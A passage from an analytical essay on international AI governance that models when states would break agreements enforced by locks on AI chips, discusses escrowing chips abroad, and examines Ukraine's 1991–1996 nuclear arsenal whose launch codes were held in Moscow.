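A state's chance of winning after a breach comes from the lead it already had, which would help it in an open race, and from surprise, which lets it race for a while before its rival starts. Exposing the breach early removes only the advantage from surprise. These points are an inference from the model, since Aarne and Petrie use a single number for both advantages.

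Roussel and colleagues model a frontrunner and a laggard that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. They give a state the same probability of winning whether both race or both pause, and a higher one if it races while the other pauses. The table uses the probabilities from the version of their model in which states are fairly confident that superintelligence is possible, and takes the prize and risk from Aarne and Petrie's main example.

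| Chance of winning an open race | Chance if the rival stays paused | Value of breaking if exposed at once | Value of breaking if never exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 0.68 | 1.10 |
| 70% | 91% | 0.95 | 1.23 |
| 80% | 95% | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| 90% | 98% | 1.22 | 1.32 |

Keeping the agreement is worth 1. The prospect of exposure therefore deters a state that is level with its rival, and even one with a 70 per cent chance of winning an open race. A state with an 80 per cent chance gains by breaking the agreement even if it is exposed. On these numbers, exposure changes the decision only for a state whose chance of winning an open race is between 39 and 74 per cent.

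The exact limits depend on the formula Roussel and colleagues chose. But no state can have more than a 100 per cent chance of winning, so surprise adds little to the chances of a state that is already far ahead, and removing that surprise would do little to help its rivals.

Aarne and Petrie's model may understate what exposure can do, because it lets rivals respond only by joining the race. With enough warning, rivals could also cut off the leading state's supplies or threaten force, which could lower its chance of winning below what it would have in a plain race.

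### Why locks can help the state that breaks them

The model can also represent Aarne and Petrie's worry that, if both sides' chips have locks, one side could secretly bypass its own while the other side's chips remain locked. They expect the first state to break the agreement to have a fairly close to 50 per cent chance of winning under a verifying agreement, but a higher chance under an enforcing one, because the rival would first have to get past its own locks.

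If this delay raises the first state's chance of winning from 55 to 80 per cent, the value of breaking the agreement in the main example rises from 0.74 to 1.08. The state would then break an enforcing agreement, although it would have kept a verifying one. The locks make a breach harder to start, but they also give any state that manages one a longer lead.

How much they lengthen it depends on whether the bypass frees chips one at a time or, like a software flaw, most of them at once. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a cheating state would pick the route least likely to get it caught. In the model, the state's chance of winning is therefore the one the best available bypass gives it, and strong defences elsewhere do not lower that chance.

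The update system could make things worse, because a state with a secret bypass could refuse to sign the next version of the rules and wait for its rival's chips to shut down completely. Letting a majority of key holders extend the old version would not prevent this in the model's two-power agreement, since a majority of two is both. If either state could sign an extension alone, each could secretly stay on old rules.

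Verifying agreements have a different weakness. Both sides keep large numbers of unlocked chips, so if the agreement collapses, the race that follows could be extremely fast and dangerous. Aarne and Petrie note that this danger may itself discourage a breach. If the race raised the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 20 per cent, a state would need an 83 per cent chance of winning before it broke the agreement. But this extra stability would come from making any breakdown more likely to end in catastrophe.

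### When a short burst would be enough

Aarne and Petrie make an exception for a short burst of forbidden use that wins a decisive advantage before the rival can respond. A state might even risk causing a catastrophe for the chance of such an advantage. Locks that took a long time to break would at least rule out a sudden attempt.

Suppose two states are level, and the first to break a verifying agreement wins outright if its burst works and otherwise has an even chance of winning. In the model's main example, breaking the agreement is worthwhile if the burst has a better than 48 per cent chance of working. For a state that already has a 70 per cent chance of winning an open race, the threshold is only 14 per cent. So a leading state could be tempted to break the agreement at odds that would deter a state level with its rival.

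Aarne and Petrie thought such a burst might have a few hours, but that covers only the time nearly continuous checks might take to detect it. Governments would need longer to respond, and a rival that was far behind would need longer still for its response to have an effect. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a scenario in which a leading country at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The country makes the second half of that progress in about three months. Even a breach that lasted three months could be over before several governments had settled on a response.

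### Whether the other side would answer

Aarne and Petrie assume that any detected breach ends the agreement and starts a race. They accept that real violations range from refusing one inspection to running a secret data centre, and that states might repair the damage from a small one. A state caught cheating could offer more transparency and accept more intrusive inspections. But finding one secret data centre would make everyone wonder how many others there were.

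Gan asks whether a country that caught its rival cheating would restart its own programme. Restarting would win back some strategic control, but it would cost money and make a catastrophe more likely. In his main example, restarting is worth 1.0 and staying paused 0.6, so the threat to restart is credible. He also tries the much higher risks of the scenario his model is based on, in which an immediate race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leading country would then rather stay paused than respond to a breach, so no amount of monitoring can deter its rival. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable.

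In Aarne and Petrie's model, a greater risk of catastrophe always makes an agreement more stable, because it makes breaking the agreement less attractive. Gan's result suggests that a greater risk can also make the agreement less stable, because a state may break its promise if it thinks its rival is too frightened to race. The leading state's rivals would have to persuade it that they would race despite the danger, or find a response other than racing.

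The chance of winning after a breach also changes while everyone is complying. Gan assumes that countries go on adding chips during a pause, so a state that breaks out later can move faster. If a breach by the leading country would take 12 months to become decisive at the start of the pause, it would take about seven months a year later and less than four after two years. The country that is behind speeds up too. In Gan's main example, the time it would need to catch up with a paused leader falls from 12 months to 5.7 over two years. If it had as many chips as the leader and were still six months behind, it would need only 4.4 months even at the start of the pause. These figures come from a scenario, not measurements, but they give rivals a reason to want limits on how many chips the leading state adds, as well as locks on the chips it has.

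## A leader strong enough to break its promise openly

In Aarne and Petrie's calculation, a state that breaks the agreement still has to win a race. Patell and Guest consider a harder case, in which the leading state, which they take to be the United States, is certain to gain a decisive advantage. They look for promises it could make beforehand that would still restrain it afterwards, but their formal model is also the fullest statement of the objection that a strong enough state would simply break its locks openly.

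### A promise that comes due after the advantage

The model has three steps. First, the leading state, which may be restrained or aggressive, makes a commitment that it can break only at a cost, *m*. The rival cannot tell which type of state it faces and must decide whether to start a preventive war, which costs each side *c* and ends the game. If there is no war, the leading state gains its decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it to threaten the rival's survival, which Patell and Guest call trampling.

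Peace is worth 0 to both sides. Trampling costs the rival V<sub>B</sub>, which is more than *c*, so a rival that expected it would rather fight. It brings an aggressive leading state a prize, V<sub>D</sub>, minus the cost *m* of breaking its word. A restrained state sees no prize in it and would only be paying the penalty. An aggressive state therefore keeps its promise only if

*m* ≥ V<sub>D</sub>

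If the prize for defecting is worth 10, a penalty of 2 won't deter the state, but a penalty of 10 will. Political scientists call this kind of commitment "tying hands" because the state loses nothing when it commits but faces a penalty if it later defects.

The basic model has no outcome in which a restrained state makes the promise and an aggressive one refuses, so the rival cannot learn from the promise itself which kind of state it faces. If there were such an outcome, the rival would attack any state that refused and leave alone any state that promised. An aggressive state would then do better to promise too. It would avoid war, and later it could break the promise if the prize exceeded the penalty and keep it otherwise. At worst it would end up with 0, which is better than losing *c*.

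The extra expense of running locked chips proves nothing about the leading state's intentions either, because the state pays it whether or not it later breaks its word. Only what an aggressive state would lose by breaking the locks can affect its behavior.

Patell and Guest find one exception. An aggressive state might fear that its rival will catch up if it leaves its advantage unused. If it considered that worse than war, and the penalty for breaking a promise was also worse than war, it would refuse to promise and so reveal that it is aggressive. With a prize of 10 and a loss of 4 from war, the penalty would have to be at least 14. But the rival responds to the refusal by attacking, so a promise is more useful for keeping the peace when it binds both kinds of state than when it tells them apart.

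### Reputation after a decisive advantage

The most familiar penalty for breaking a promise is a loss of reputation. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to gain from it. Other states could punish the breach only in later dealings, and a state with a decisive advantage might, as Patell and Guest put it, "outgrow the international system entirely". Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, similarly finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do before gaining such an advantage that would bind it afterwards.

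The penalty for breaking the promise would probably not fall to zero. Patell and Guest think the United States might prefer to outgrow its adversaries peacefully rather than rule over them as a tyrant. Delaney adds that winning would still have downsides, even though a decisive advantage makes failure very unlikely. A confrontation with China could divert resources from rapid economic growth and end profitable trade, and it would put American cities at some risk if part of China's nuclear arsenal survived. These downsides reduce the gain from breaking the promise, though Patell and Guest do not expect reputation alone to make a promise credible.

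Domestic law could add to the penalty. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more say over any decision to strike first, but an AI-enabled attack might fall outside rules written for ordinary wars. The War Powers Consultation Act, a 2014 bill that never passed, covered combat that involved members of the armed forces and that lasted more than a week or was expected by the president to do so. A strike by autonomous weapons might meet neither condition. The rules on covert action also have exceptions that could keep most of Congress uninformed indefinitely, so even the domestic penalty depends on someone finding out in time.

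The model also shows how much a possible change of government, or of heart, matters to the rival. Suppose a restrained leading state has a chance *p* of turning aggressive by the time it gains its advantage, and would then trample its rival. By waiting, the rival can expect to lose *p* × V<sub>B</sub>, and by fighting now it loses *c*. It holds back only if

*p* ≤ *c* / V<sub>B</sub>

If the rival loses 4 from war and 100 from being trampled, it will tolerate up to a 4 per cent chance that the leading state changes its mind. Rivals could easily think the risk is higher, since no official has ever held that much power. The condition matters only when the penalty is too small to restrain an aggressive government, because a large enough penalty would work whoever was in office.

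### Giving the rival a second chance to act

In Patell and Guest's model, the rival moves only once, before it can know what the leading state will do. By the time the leading state breaks its promise, its advantage is complete and the rival has no move left. That sequence makes sense for a promise about how to use a finished capability. But if the leading state has to break its locks to finish building the capability, the breach comes before its advantage is complete, and the rival may get another move.

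An extension of the model, which is not in their paper, can include this move. Suppose the leading state starts to break its locks and the rival acts in time with probability *q*. The leading state then gets no advantage and pays *c* for the conflict. Otherwise it gets V<sub>D</sub> − *m*, as before. Breaking the locks pays only when

*q* < (V<sub>D</sub> − *m*) / (V<sub>D</sub> − *m* + *c*)

Suppose the penalty is 2 and the leading state loses 4 in a conflict. If the prize is worth 10, the threshold is 0.67, so the state keeps its promise if the rival has a better than two-in-three chance of stopping it. In the original model, the same state always breaks its promise. If the prize is worth 100, the threshold rises to 0.96.

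Even the lower figure is hard to reach. The rival has to notice the breach, attribute it, decide to act and then act effectively. If each step has a 90 per cent chance of success once the earlier steps have succeeded, the rival will stop the breach only 66 per cent of the time.

The thresholds assume that the leading state suffers the penalty only if its breach succeeds. If it loses its reputation either way, they fall to 0.57 and 0.94. The formula then has the same form as the one *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives for a nuclear first strike, in which the attacker weighs the gain from disarming its enemy against the retaliation it will suffer if it fails. By contrast, the paper argues that no threat of retaliation is credible in the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, because the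 winner will dominate the loser in every domain. A lock is meant to restore the threat by exposing the attempt before it succeeds.

Whether it can do so depends heavily on *c*. The table keeps the penalty at 2 and shows how high the chance of being stopped must be for the leading state to do better by keeping its promise.

| Cost of conflict to the leading state (*c*) | Threshold for *q* if the prize is 10 | Threshold for *q* if the prize is 100 |
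|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the leading state would lose as much from conflict as it stands to gain, an even chance of being stopped is enough to deter it. If it would lose nothing from conflict, it may as well try unless it is certain to fail. The bottom row shows the objection in its pure form, where everyone sees the breach but nobody can make the leading state regret it.

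Both *q* and *c* probably fall as a breach goes on, because the leading state is getting stronger. Suppose the prize is 10 and the rival has an even chance of stopping the breach. If the rival acts early, when the leading state would still lose 20 in a conflict, breaking the locks is worth −6 to the leading state. If it acts late, when the leading state would lose only 1, breaking them is worth 3.5. Early warning therefore gives the rival more time to act and lets it act while a conflict would do the leading state more harm.

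The second move also affects whether the rival starts a war today. With a chance *p* that the leading state will try to trample it, the rival now holds back if

*p* ≤ *c* / (*qc* + (1 − *q*)V<sub>B</sub>)

With the earlier values of 4 for war and 100 for trampling, a rival that could not stop a breach later tolerates a 4 per cent chance of one. If it has an even chance of stopping a breach, it tolerates 8 per cent, and if it has a 90 per cent chance, it tolerates 29 per cent. So locks could avert a preventive war even if they were not good enough to deter an aggressive state from breaking them. This would hold whoever governed the leading state, because the locks' warning does not depend on that state's intentions. The gain would be smaller if a later war were worse for the rival than one today, as it probably would be.

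None of this helps if the leading state can reach a decisive advantage without tampering with the locks, or can use a software flaw to bypass them undetected. In both cases *q* is close to zero and the original model applies.

### How much a conflict would still cost the leading state

Between nuclear powers, *c* depends mainly on whether the weaker side could still retaliate. Rendall and colleagues describe the fear that advanced AI could find and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that lets nothing through. They also report Fearon's rebuttal, from a chapter in RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), that the threatened state could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

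Part of the difficulty, according to Delaney, is that a state can keep its nuclear command systems off every network, out of reach of cyberattack. An attacker might send swarms of tiny drones to jam the missile launchers, but it would be unlikely to get them all, and dozens of warheads might survive. Delaney still sees about a 70 per cent chance that China will come to expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence, so a rival can fear an advantage that the leading state would never obtain.

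If dozens of warheads would survive, the cost of a conflict belongs in the top row of the table or well above it, and even a modest chance of a response would deter almost any leading state. But a rival in that position has less need of a lock, since it could still retaliate at the end. Locks would be most useful between the two extremes, when the leading state could eventually escape retaliation but has not yet done so. Even then, the rival would have to be willing to risk nuclear war over altered chips, and the leading state might doubt that it was.

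Other sceptics question how much a lead in AI would be worth. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), argue that very advanced AI might give a decisive advantage over a state with today's AI but not over one whose AI was only slightly behind. If rivals can steal the leading state's models or sabotage its work, it may never get far enough ahead. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that even a perfect intelligence can lose in war, because opponents learn to be unpredictable. It is also unclear how long a lead would last. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) describes the dispute between those who expect rivals to erode an early lead by investing and imitating, and those who think AGI could make it permanent.

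Mazarr (2026), in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. If he is right, no single moment would give one state the chance to impose its will on everyone, and a state would gain little from any one breach, which favours restraint.

Gradual progress could also make it harder to know when to respond. Delaney lists the lack of clear red lines among the reasons China might not act. The United States could add computing power and enlarge its training runs a little at a time, with no step big enough to justify a crisis. A lock would provide a clearer line, because the leading state has either bypassed it or not. Delaney notes that vague lines can also deter. Russia does not know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, and this uncertainty makes it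 more cautious.

### Chips held abroad as a forfeit

A leading state could make its promise more credible by giving others control of something valuable. Patell and Guest's proposal to house AI chips abroad is a form of escrow, in which a third party holds property and returns it only if the state keeps its word. They see three difficulties with escrow.

One question is when to give the property back. If the date is fixed in advance, an aggressive state can wait for it and then attack. This is why Patell and Guest favour chips, which could stay abroad indefinitely. Alternatively, the third party could hold the property until some years after the United States reached an agreed level of AI. That would give rivals a period of relative safety to negotiate or catch up.

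It is also hard to say how much property would be enough for a state that AI may make far richer. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the amount as the American economy grows, or using things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as historical artefacts. In the extended model, a forfeit worth 5 would raise the penalty from 2 to 7. This would lower the threshold for *q* from 0.67 to 0.43 if the prize is 10, but leave it at 0.96 if the prize is 100.

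The last difficulty is that a state able to overpower its rivals could probably also take its chips back from the third party by force. The third party could destroy the chips as soon as it saw an attack begin, so the United States would have to strike the third party and the rival at the same time. That is harder than attacking the rival alone, but perhaps not much harder for a state with a decisive advantage.

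Escrow and locks could make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Patell and Guest would have the United States forfeit the chips when it trampled someone, but by then it might no longer need them. If the third party acted when the United States broke its locks, the United States would lose the chips while they still mattered. The loss would also slow its breakout. If half of the leading state's chips were abroad and its progress was proportional to its number of chips, a 12-month breakout would take 24 months. The leading state could prepare by copying its trained models home and building more chips there, so rivals would still need to count its domestic chips.

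Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), describe a more elaborate version, in which a third country or an international body controls a data centre that both sides inspect. A state with chips there would lose some of its computing power if it left the agreement. Harack and colleagues suggest that states move their chips gradually and in step, so that each move reassures the other side before the next. Each state might keep the right to wipe or destroy the machines if it feared for its secrets.

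They also point out that the host can always seize the site. A leading state would therefore have to trust its host not to side with its rivals, and the rivals would have to trust the host not to give in to pressure from the leading state. Using several hosts would make it harder for any one to extract concessions. Security is the main technical obstacle, because Harack and colleagues know of no public method that would reliably protect such a site from the most capable states. In Patell and Guest's formal version, the leading state loses its deposit even if the rival attacks first, so it might be reluctant to hand over much.

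Licences for the leading state's domestic chips could also serve as a forfeit if its rivals issue them, because it could lose the use of the chips by leaving the agreement. If it runs the licensing system itself under inspection, it can leave and keep using them. If every key holder must sign each licence, an attack that destroys a single key stops all future licences, so each place that stores a key becomes a weak point for the leading state.

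Patell and Guest also consider an automatic penalty. For example, a switch could cut the power to crucial military data centres if it detected an American first strike. If a breach of the locks triggered the switch instead, it would act earlier and avoid the months that governments might spend deliberating. But a false alarm, or a signal forged by an enemy, could disable American defences at the worst time. Patell and Guest regard all these arrangements as speculative and think the United States would be very unlikely to accept them today.

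### Rivals who are not sure

Patell and Guest are more hopeful once they drop the assumption that everyone expects the worst. Rivals who are unsure of the leading state's power and aims need less reassurance than the rival in the model. Rivals may also expect any advantage to be temporary, in which case the promise only has to hold until they catch up or find strengths of their own.

Three shorter pieces from 2026 that Patell and Guest cite also recommend restraint or something close to it, but none relies on a binding promise. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally renounce attacks on each other's AI programmes, and that the United States avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest it wants to subjugate others. He thinks the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, so he also recommends better intelligence, continued investment to keep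 pace, and above all resilience, which includes hiding, dispersing and hardening AI facilities.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), the longer version of the essay that Patell and Guest cite, also puts resilience first. Frelinger and Mueller think the belief in an overwhelming first-mover advantage is itself dangerous, because it drives states into an all-out race. They want the United States to protect its AI industry and prepare to counter its adversaries' AI-enabled weapons.

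Resilience partly conflicts with the tripwire argument. If the leading state hides and hardens its data centres, its rivals find it harder to count its chips and stop a breach in time, so *q* falls. Mazarr would answer that security comes from each side's ability to retaliate, as it did in the Cold War, not from its ability to halt the other's AI programme. That is reassuring only if the weaker side's means of retaliation survive.

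In *AI and Grand Strategy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, Lonergan and Jensen use "restraint" differently, to mean fewer military commitments and more attention to the economy. They argue that China's pursuit of AI dominance does not threaten the existence of the United States, partly because of American nuclear weapons, and they expect several centres of power to persist. By the same reasoning, China's nuclear weapons should protect it from an American lead, but this would reassure Chinese leaders only if they believed it.

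Doubt can do much to restrain a rival, but that restraint could easily disappear. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 40 per cent chance that the leading state would then get one, and a 25 per cent chance that it would then trample its rivals. The overall risk of being trampled is 5 per cent, just above the 4 per cent that this rival tolerates if it rates the harm from war at 4 and the harm from being trampled at 100. A measure that lowered the last estimate to 15 per cent would reduce the overall risk to 3 per cent, and the rival would hold back.

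But Patell and Guest warn that governments may worry more about a decisive advantage as AI improves, even if nobody knows whether one is possible. If the rival raised its first two estimates to 80 per cent each, the overall risk would be almost 10 per cent despite the reassurance. The rival would then hold back only if the locks gave it at least a 61 per cent chance of stopping a breach in time.

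## Ukraine, 1991–1996: missiles whose launch codes were held in Moscow

No state has yet given its rivals keys to its AI chips, so evidence about how such locks work in practice has to come from other weapons. The closest match is the nuclear arsenal that Ukraine inherited when the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. Until the last warheads left in June 1996, Moscow held the launch codes for the missiles in Ukraine's possession.

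### A veto that depended on one general

Ukraine's arsenal was the third largest in the world. Sinovets and Budjeryn (2017), in *Interpreting the Bomb*, count 176 intercontinental missiles in silos, with 1,240 warheads: 130 SS-19s with six each and 46 SS-24s with ten each. Ukraine also had 44 long-range bombers. The same study counts 1,068 nuclear weapons for them, while Blair's *Ukraine's Nuclear Backlash* (1993) gives about 670. The lower figure fits better with the total of some 1,900 strategic warheads in *The Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025), a journal forum on Mariana Budjeryn's *Inheriting the Bomb* (2022). Ukraine also had 2,883 tactical weapons, which are short-range weapons for the battlefield.

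When the Soviet Union dissolved, Mikhail Gorbachev handed the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear launch to Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia. Yeltsin had agreed to consult the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan over a special telephone line before using nuclear weapons. But they had no technical means to stop him, and according to Kazakhstan's president, Yeltsin signed a secret decree that let him skip the call in an emergency.

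Leonid Kravchuk, Ukraine's president, wanted a "blocking button" that would stop Moscow from firing missiles from Ukrainian soil. In April 1992 the head of a Kharkiv firm that designed missile guidance systems told Ukraine's Defence Council that nobody could add one without Russia's cooperation. Kravchuk settled for a spoken code, which he shared with the general commanding the missile army in Ukraine. The general was not to carry out an order from Moscow without it. Ukrainian officials assured American diplomats that no missile would fly unless Kravchuk agreed, but Budjeryn points out that this depended entirely on the general's loyalty. A flexHEG would instead build the key holders' veto into the hardware.

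Moscow's own control of the codes had weakened during the failed coup of August 1991, when the plotters cut Gorbachev's communications and took his nuclear briefcase. He was without it for about 73 hours, and Sokov concludes in *Controlling Soviet/Russian Nuclear Weapons in Times of Instability* that the plotters gained full access to the command system during that time. A state whose weapons are locked with codes held by a foreign government therefore also has to worry about who would get the codes if that government fell.

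### Locks that buy time

In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in NATO countries, where allied forces were to fire some of them in a war. A host government that seized the weapons would not have had the codes. The United States still keeps nuclear bombs in several European countries.

The Soviet system had codes at more than one level. The Moscow Times distinguished the codes that authorise a strike from "enabling" codes further down the chain, which allow the missiles to fire.

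Sinovets and Budjeryn quote Blair, an expert on nuclear command systems, as calling the links on the cruise missiles in Ukraine "just gimmicks designed to buy time". But such a lock only has to hold until others can act, so how strong it needs to be depends on how quickly they can do so.

One way to act is to take the weapons away. According to Sokov, nationalists in Azerbaijan reportedly tried to seize tactical nuclear weapons around Baku in January 1990. The Soviet military flew weapons out, and by spring 1991 it had probably withdrawn them from every republic except Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan.

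Russia was just as anxious to get the tactical weapons out of Ukraine, perhaps because it did not trust the locks on them. Budjeryn writes that all Soviet tactical weapons had permissive action links. Sinovets objects that the Russian general who oversaw nuclear storage from 1992 said the links were not fully installed until 1993. If Russian officers could not be sure which weapons in Ukraine had locks, they could not count on locks to delay unauthorized use.

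### Estimates from a few months to a year and a half

Blair gave one of the shortest estimates of how long Ukraine would have needed to gain control of the missiles. He wrote in mid-1993 that it might bypass their locks and retarget them within "several months". Experts in Russia's missile forces estimated nine months, according to Sokov. Time reported that senior Russian officers expected Ukraine to break the codes in six months to a year. Another Time article, *Arms Control*, put Ukraine 12 to 18 months away from being able to retarget or fire the missiles. Sinovets and Budjeryn give a range of six to 18 months, based on two studies from 1993. Hands wrote in *A Black Sea spat with doomsday in waiting* in June 1993 that the SS-24s could be ready by the autumn, but he was a novelist relying on unnamed officers.

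These figures differ partly because breaking the code on a cruise missile is a different task from firing an intercontinental missile at a chosen target in Russia. The Russian officers among the sources also had a motive to sound alarmed, since they wanted the West to press Ukraine to disarm. Blair's estimate assumed that Russia would let the work go ahead. If Russia used force to stop it, the time Ukraine needed would matter much less than how early Russia noticed.

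Defeating the locks would not have given Ukraine a usable deterrent straight away either. The SS-24 could not hit anything closer than 2,700 kilometres, so Moscow and the rest of European Russia were too near. The older SS-19 had been tested at ranges of about 1,000 kilometres, roughly the distance from its base in western Ukraine to Moscow, but its service life was due to end in 1998 and its fuel was highly toxic. The bombers' weapons had the weakest safeguards, but the Russian military had reportedly removed the targeting data from the bombers' cruise missiles before the troops guarding them changed allegiance.

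### Taking over everything except the codes

Ukraine took control of the people and buildings around the weapons in small steps, most of them public. When it declared independence in August 1991, its parliament claimed authority over every military unit on its territory. In February 1992 about half the officers of a heavy-bomber division swore allegiance to Ukraine. Their commander later said he had refused an order to move all the heavy bombers to Russia.

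On 23 February Kravchuk halted the transfer of tactical weapons to Russia, but he did not announce this until 12 March. On 5 April he put the strategic forces under Ukraine's "administrative control", which was supposed to cover everything except command and launch. In May the staff of two warhead stores at air bases took the Ukrainian oath, and according to Sokov the remaining storage staff had done the same by 1993. He thinks this made Ukraine a nuclear state in practice, lacking only the launch codes.

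The Russian military seems to have known who was guarding the warheads. Retired Russian officers later told Steven Pifer, an American negotiator, that they had trusted their former colleagues in Ukraine to act responsibly. But until Ukrainian officials corrected it in the autumn of 1993, the State Department believed that Russians ran the warhead stores, some of which had changed hands more than a year earlier. In her book, Budjeryn made a similar mistake about the central stores, which she has since acknowledged. The code locks could not reveal who was guarding a weapon, because they controlled only whether it would work.

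Evidence that Ukraine was working on the codes themselves was much weaker. Sokov reports that the Kharkiv guidance firm was doing such work, probably until the end of 1992. In 1993 the Russian military and the CIA allegedly detected attempts to interfere with the command system. Sinovets and Budjeryn find these reports hard to corroborate or to distinguish from Russian efforts to raise the alarm.

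Ukraine had also stopped letting Russian engineers service the missiles, and Time saw little doubt that Ukraine had decided to become a nuclear power. Sinovets and Budjeryn, who searched the archives and interviewed several leaders, found no such decision. They think Ukraine was mainly trying to strengthen its negotiating position. Other states therefore had plenty of warning that something was happening, but they could not tell whether it was a breach or a bargaining tactic.

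### Threats from Moscow, money from Washington

When Ukraine stopped sending tactical nuclear weapons to Russia, Russian officials warned that those still in Ukraine "may be destroyed at their current locations", according to an American intelligence report that Sinovets quotes. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) records a warning that any attempt to interfere with the command systems would be a direct military threat to Russia. Time reported hints from very high levels in Moscow that Russia might attack Ukraine to keep it from gaining control of the weapons. American officials took these hints seriously.

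The two presidents settled the dispute over tactical weapons within weeks. On 11 April 1992 they agreed that Ukrainian representatives could check that Russia was destroying the warheads. The shipments resumed that month and finished in May.

The strategic weapons took much longer, and here the United States relied mainly on money. The warheads contained highly enriched uranium, which Russia could dilute and sell as reactor fuel, and the United States had agreed to buy $8 billion to $13 billion worth. In *Telephone Call Proposal*, a White House memo for a call to Kravchuk, Burns and Gottemoeller (1993) suggested that the president tell him, if he asked, that the United States would not carry out the purchase until Russia agreed to share the proceeds fairly with Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan.

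Two other proposals would have put the warheads out of everyone's reach. Les Aspin, the American defence secretary, suggested moving them from the missiles into international custody before sending them to Russia. Blair wanted Ukraine, Russia and the United States each to store warheads on their own territory, monitored by inspectors from all three. This would have made it harder for Ukraine to change its mind, and the American inspectors at its storage site would have given it some protection from Russia.

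After talks between Russia and Ukraine failed in September 1993, the United States joined the negotiations directly. In the Trilateral Statement of January 1994, Ukraine agreed to send all its strategic warheads to Russia. Russia would compensate Ukraine for the uranium in them with fuel for Ukrainian power stations. The United States would pay for dismantling the missiles, silos and bombers, and promised at least $175 million. By April 1996 it had committed almost $400 million, according to Atomic Archive's *The US-Russia-Ukraine Trilateral Statement and Annex*. In December 1994 Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state, and Russia, the United States and Britain gave it security assurances in the Budapest Memorandum.

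### Why Ukraine gave the weapons up

The locks cannot be the whole explanation. Even the longest estimate, 18 months from the Soviet break-up, ended in June 1993, seven months before the Trilateral Statement and three years before the last warheads left. If Ukraine had started work at independence and Russia had not intervened, it could probably have controlled some of the weapons before it agreed to give them up.

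Accounts differ on whether Ukraine ever wanted independent control of the missiles. Kravchuk and Yuriy Kostenko, who led the members of parliament most reluctant to disarm, both said later that Ukraine never seriously considered it. The former chief of the general staff said that nobody had asked his staff to draw up options for it. Sokov believes that political leaders did consider it but that military and technical experts talked them out of it. He describes a study from the autumn of 1991 in which the Ukrainian military concluded that control was possible in principle but advised against it because of everything else a nuclear force would need. Sinovets also thinks that Kravchuk was interested in a Ukrainian deterrent in early 1992. The later interviews are not conclusive, because people who gave up such weapons may prefer to remember that they never wanted them.

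Sinovets and Budjeryn suggest that Ukrainian leaders were not used to thinking about deterrence. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, they tended to ask what would happen if they fired a missile, and were horrified by the answer. They gave less thought to what the threat of firing one might prevent.

Cost was a more practical obstacle to keeping a nuclear force. In 1993 Ukraine's space agency estimated that it would cost $3 billion to develop a new guidance system and build plants for enriching uranium and making warheads. The foreign ministry expected to spend another $400 million to $500 million a year once the existing warheads wore out, in five to ten years. The economy was shrinking fast, and Ukraine depended on Russian fuel for the nuclear plants that supplied about 30 per cent of its energy. According to The Independent, Russia's foreign minister claimed that the warheads in Ukraine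 were safe for only another 24 months, though he had strong reason to exaggerate.

Sinovets and Budjeryn doubt that cost was decisive. Pakistan and North Korea built bombs from a weaker starting point, and Ukraine could have pressed Russia to maintain the warheads, because Ukrainian factories serviced some of Russia's missiles. The National Interest's *Deceit, Dread, and Disbelief* argues that archival records contradict the usual view that Ukraine could not have operated the weapons.

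But Ukraine would have had to bear these costs in the face of American opposition. Washington made clear very early that it would judge the new states by whether they gave up nuclear weapons, and Sokov lists this first among the reasons the dispute ended peacefully. Pifer thinks that if Ukraine had kept the weapons, it would have lost its partnership with the United States and Western support for loans it badly needed. Cost and American pressure seem to explain the outcome better than the locks do. The locks helped by ruling out a quick seizure, which left time for the pressure and the offers of money to work.

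Mearsheimer (1993), in *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*, thought it was a mistake to press Ukraine to give up its nuclear weapons. He argued that conventional weapons could not defend Ukraine against a nuclear-armed Russia, and that no other state would give it a meaningful security guarantee. Steven Miller of Harvard argued the opposite in *The Case Against a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*, published in Foreign Affairs. After a campaign group gave both articles to the Ukrainian parliament, members asked for 70 more copies of Mearsheimer's and none of Miller's.

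Mearsheimer was right about the guarantees. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022, and the Budapest Memorandum specified no consequences for a breach. Pifer concedes that Kyiv might have decided differently if it had seriously expected an invasion. But to follow Mearsheimer's advice, Ukraine would have had to get through the months between starting work on the locks and having missiles it could aim at Russia. Russia would have had the strongest reason to attack during those months, before Ukraine had a deterrent.

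### The stronger side held the keys

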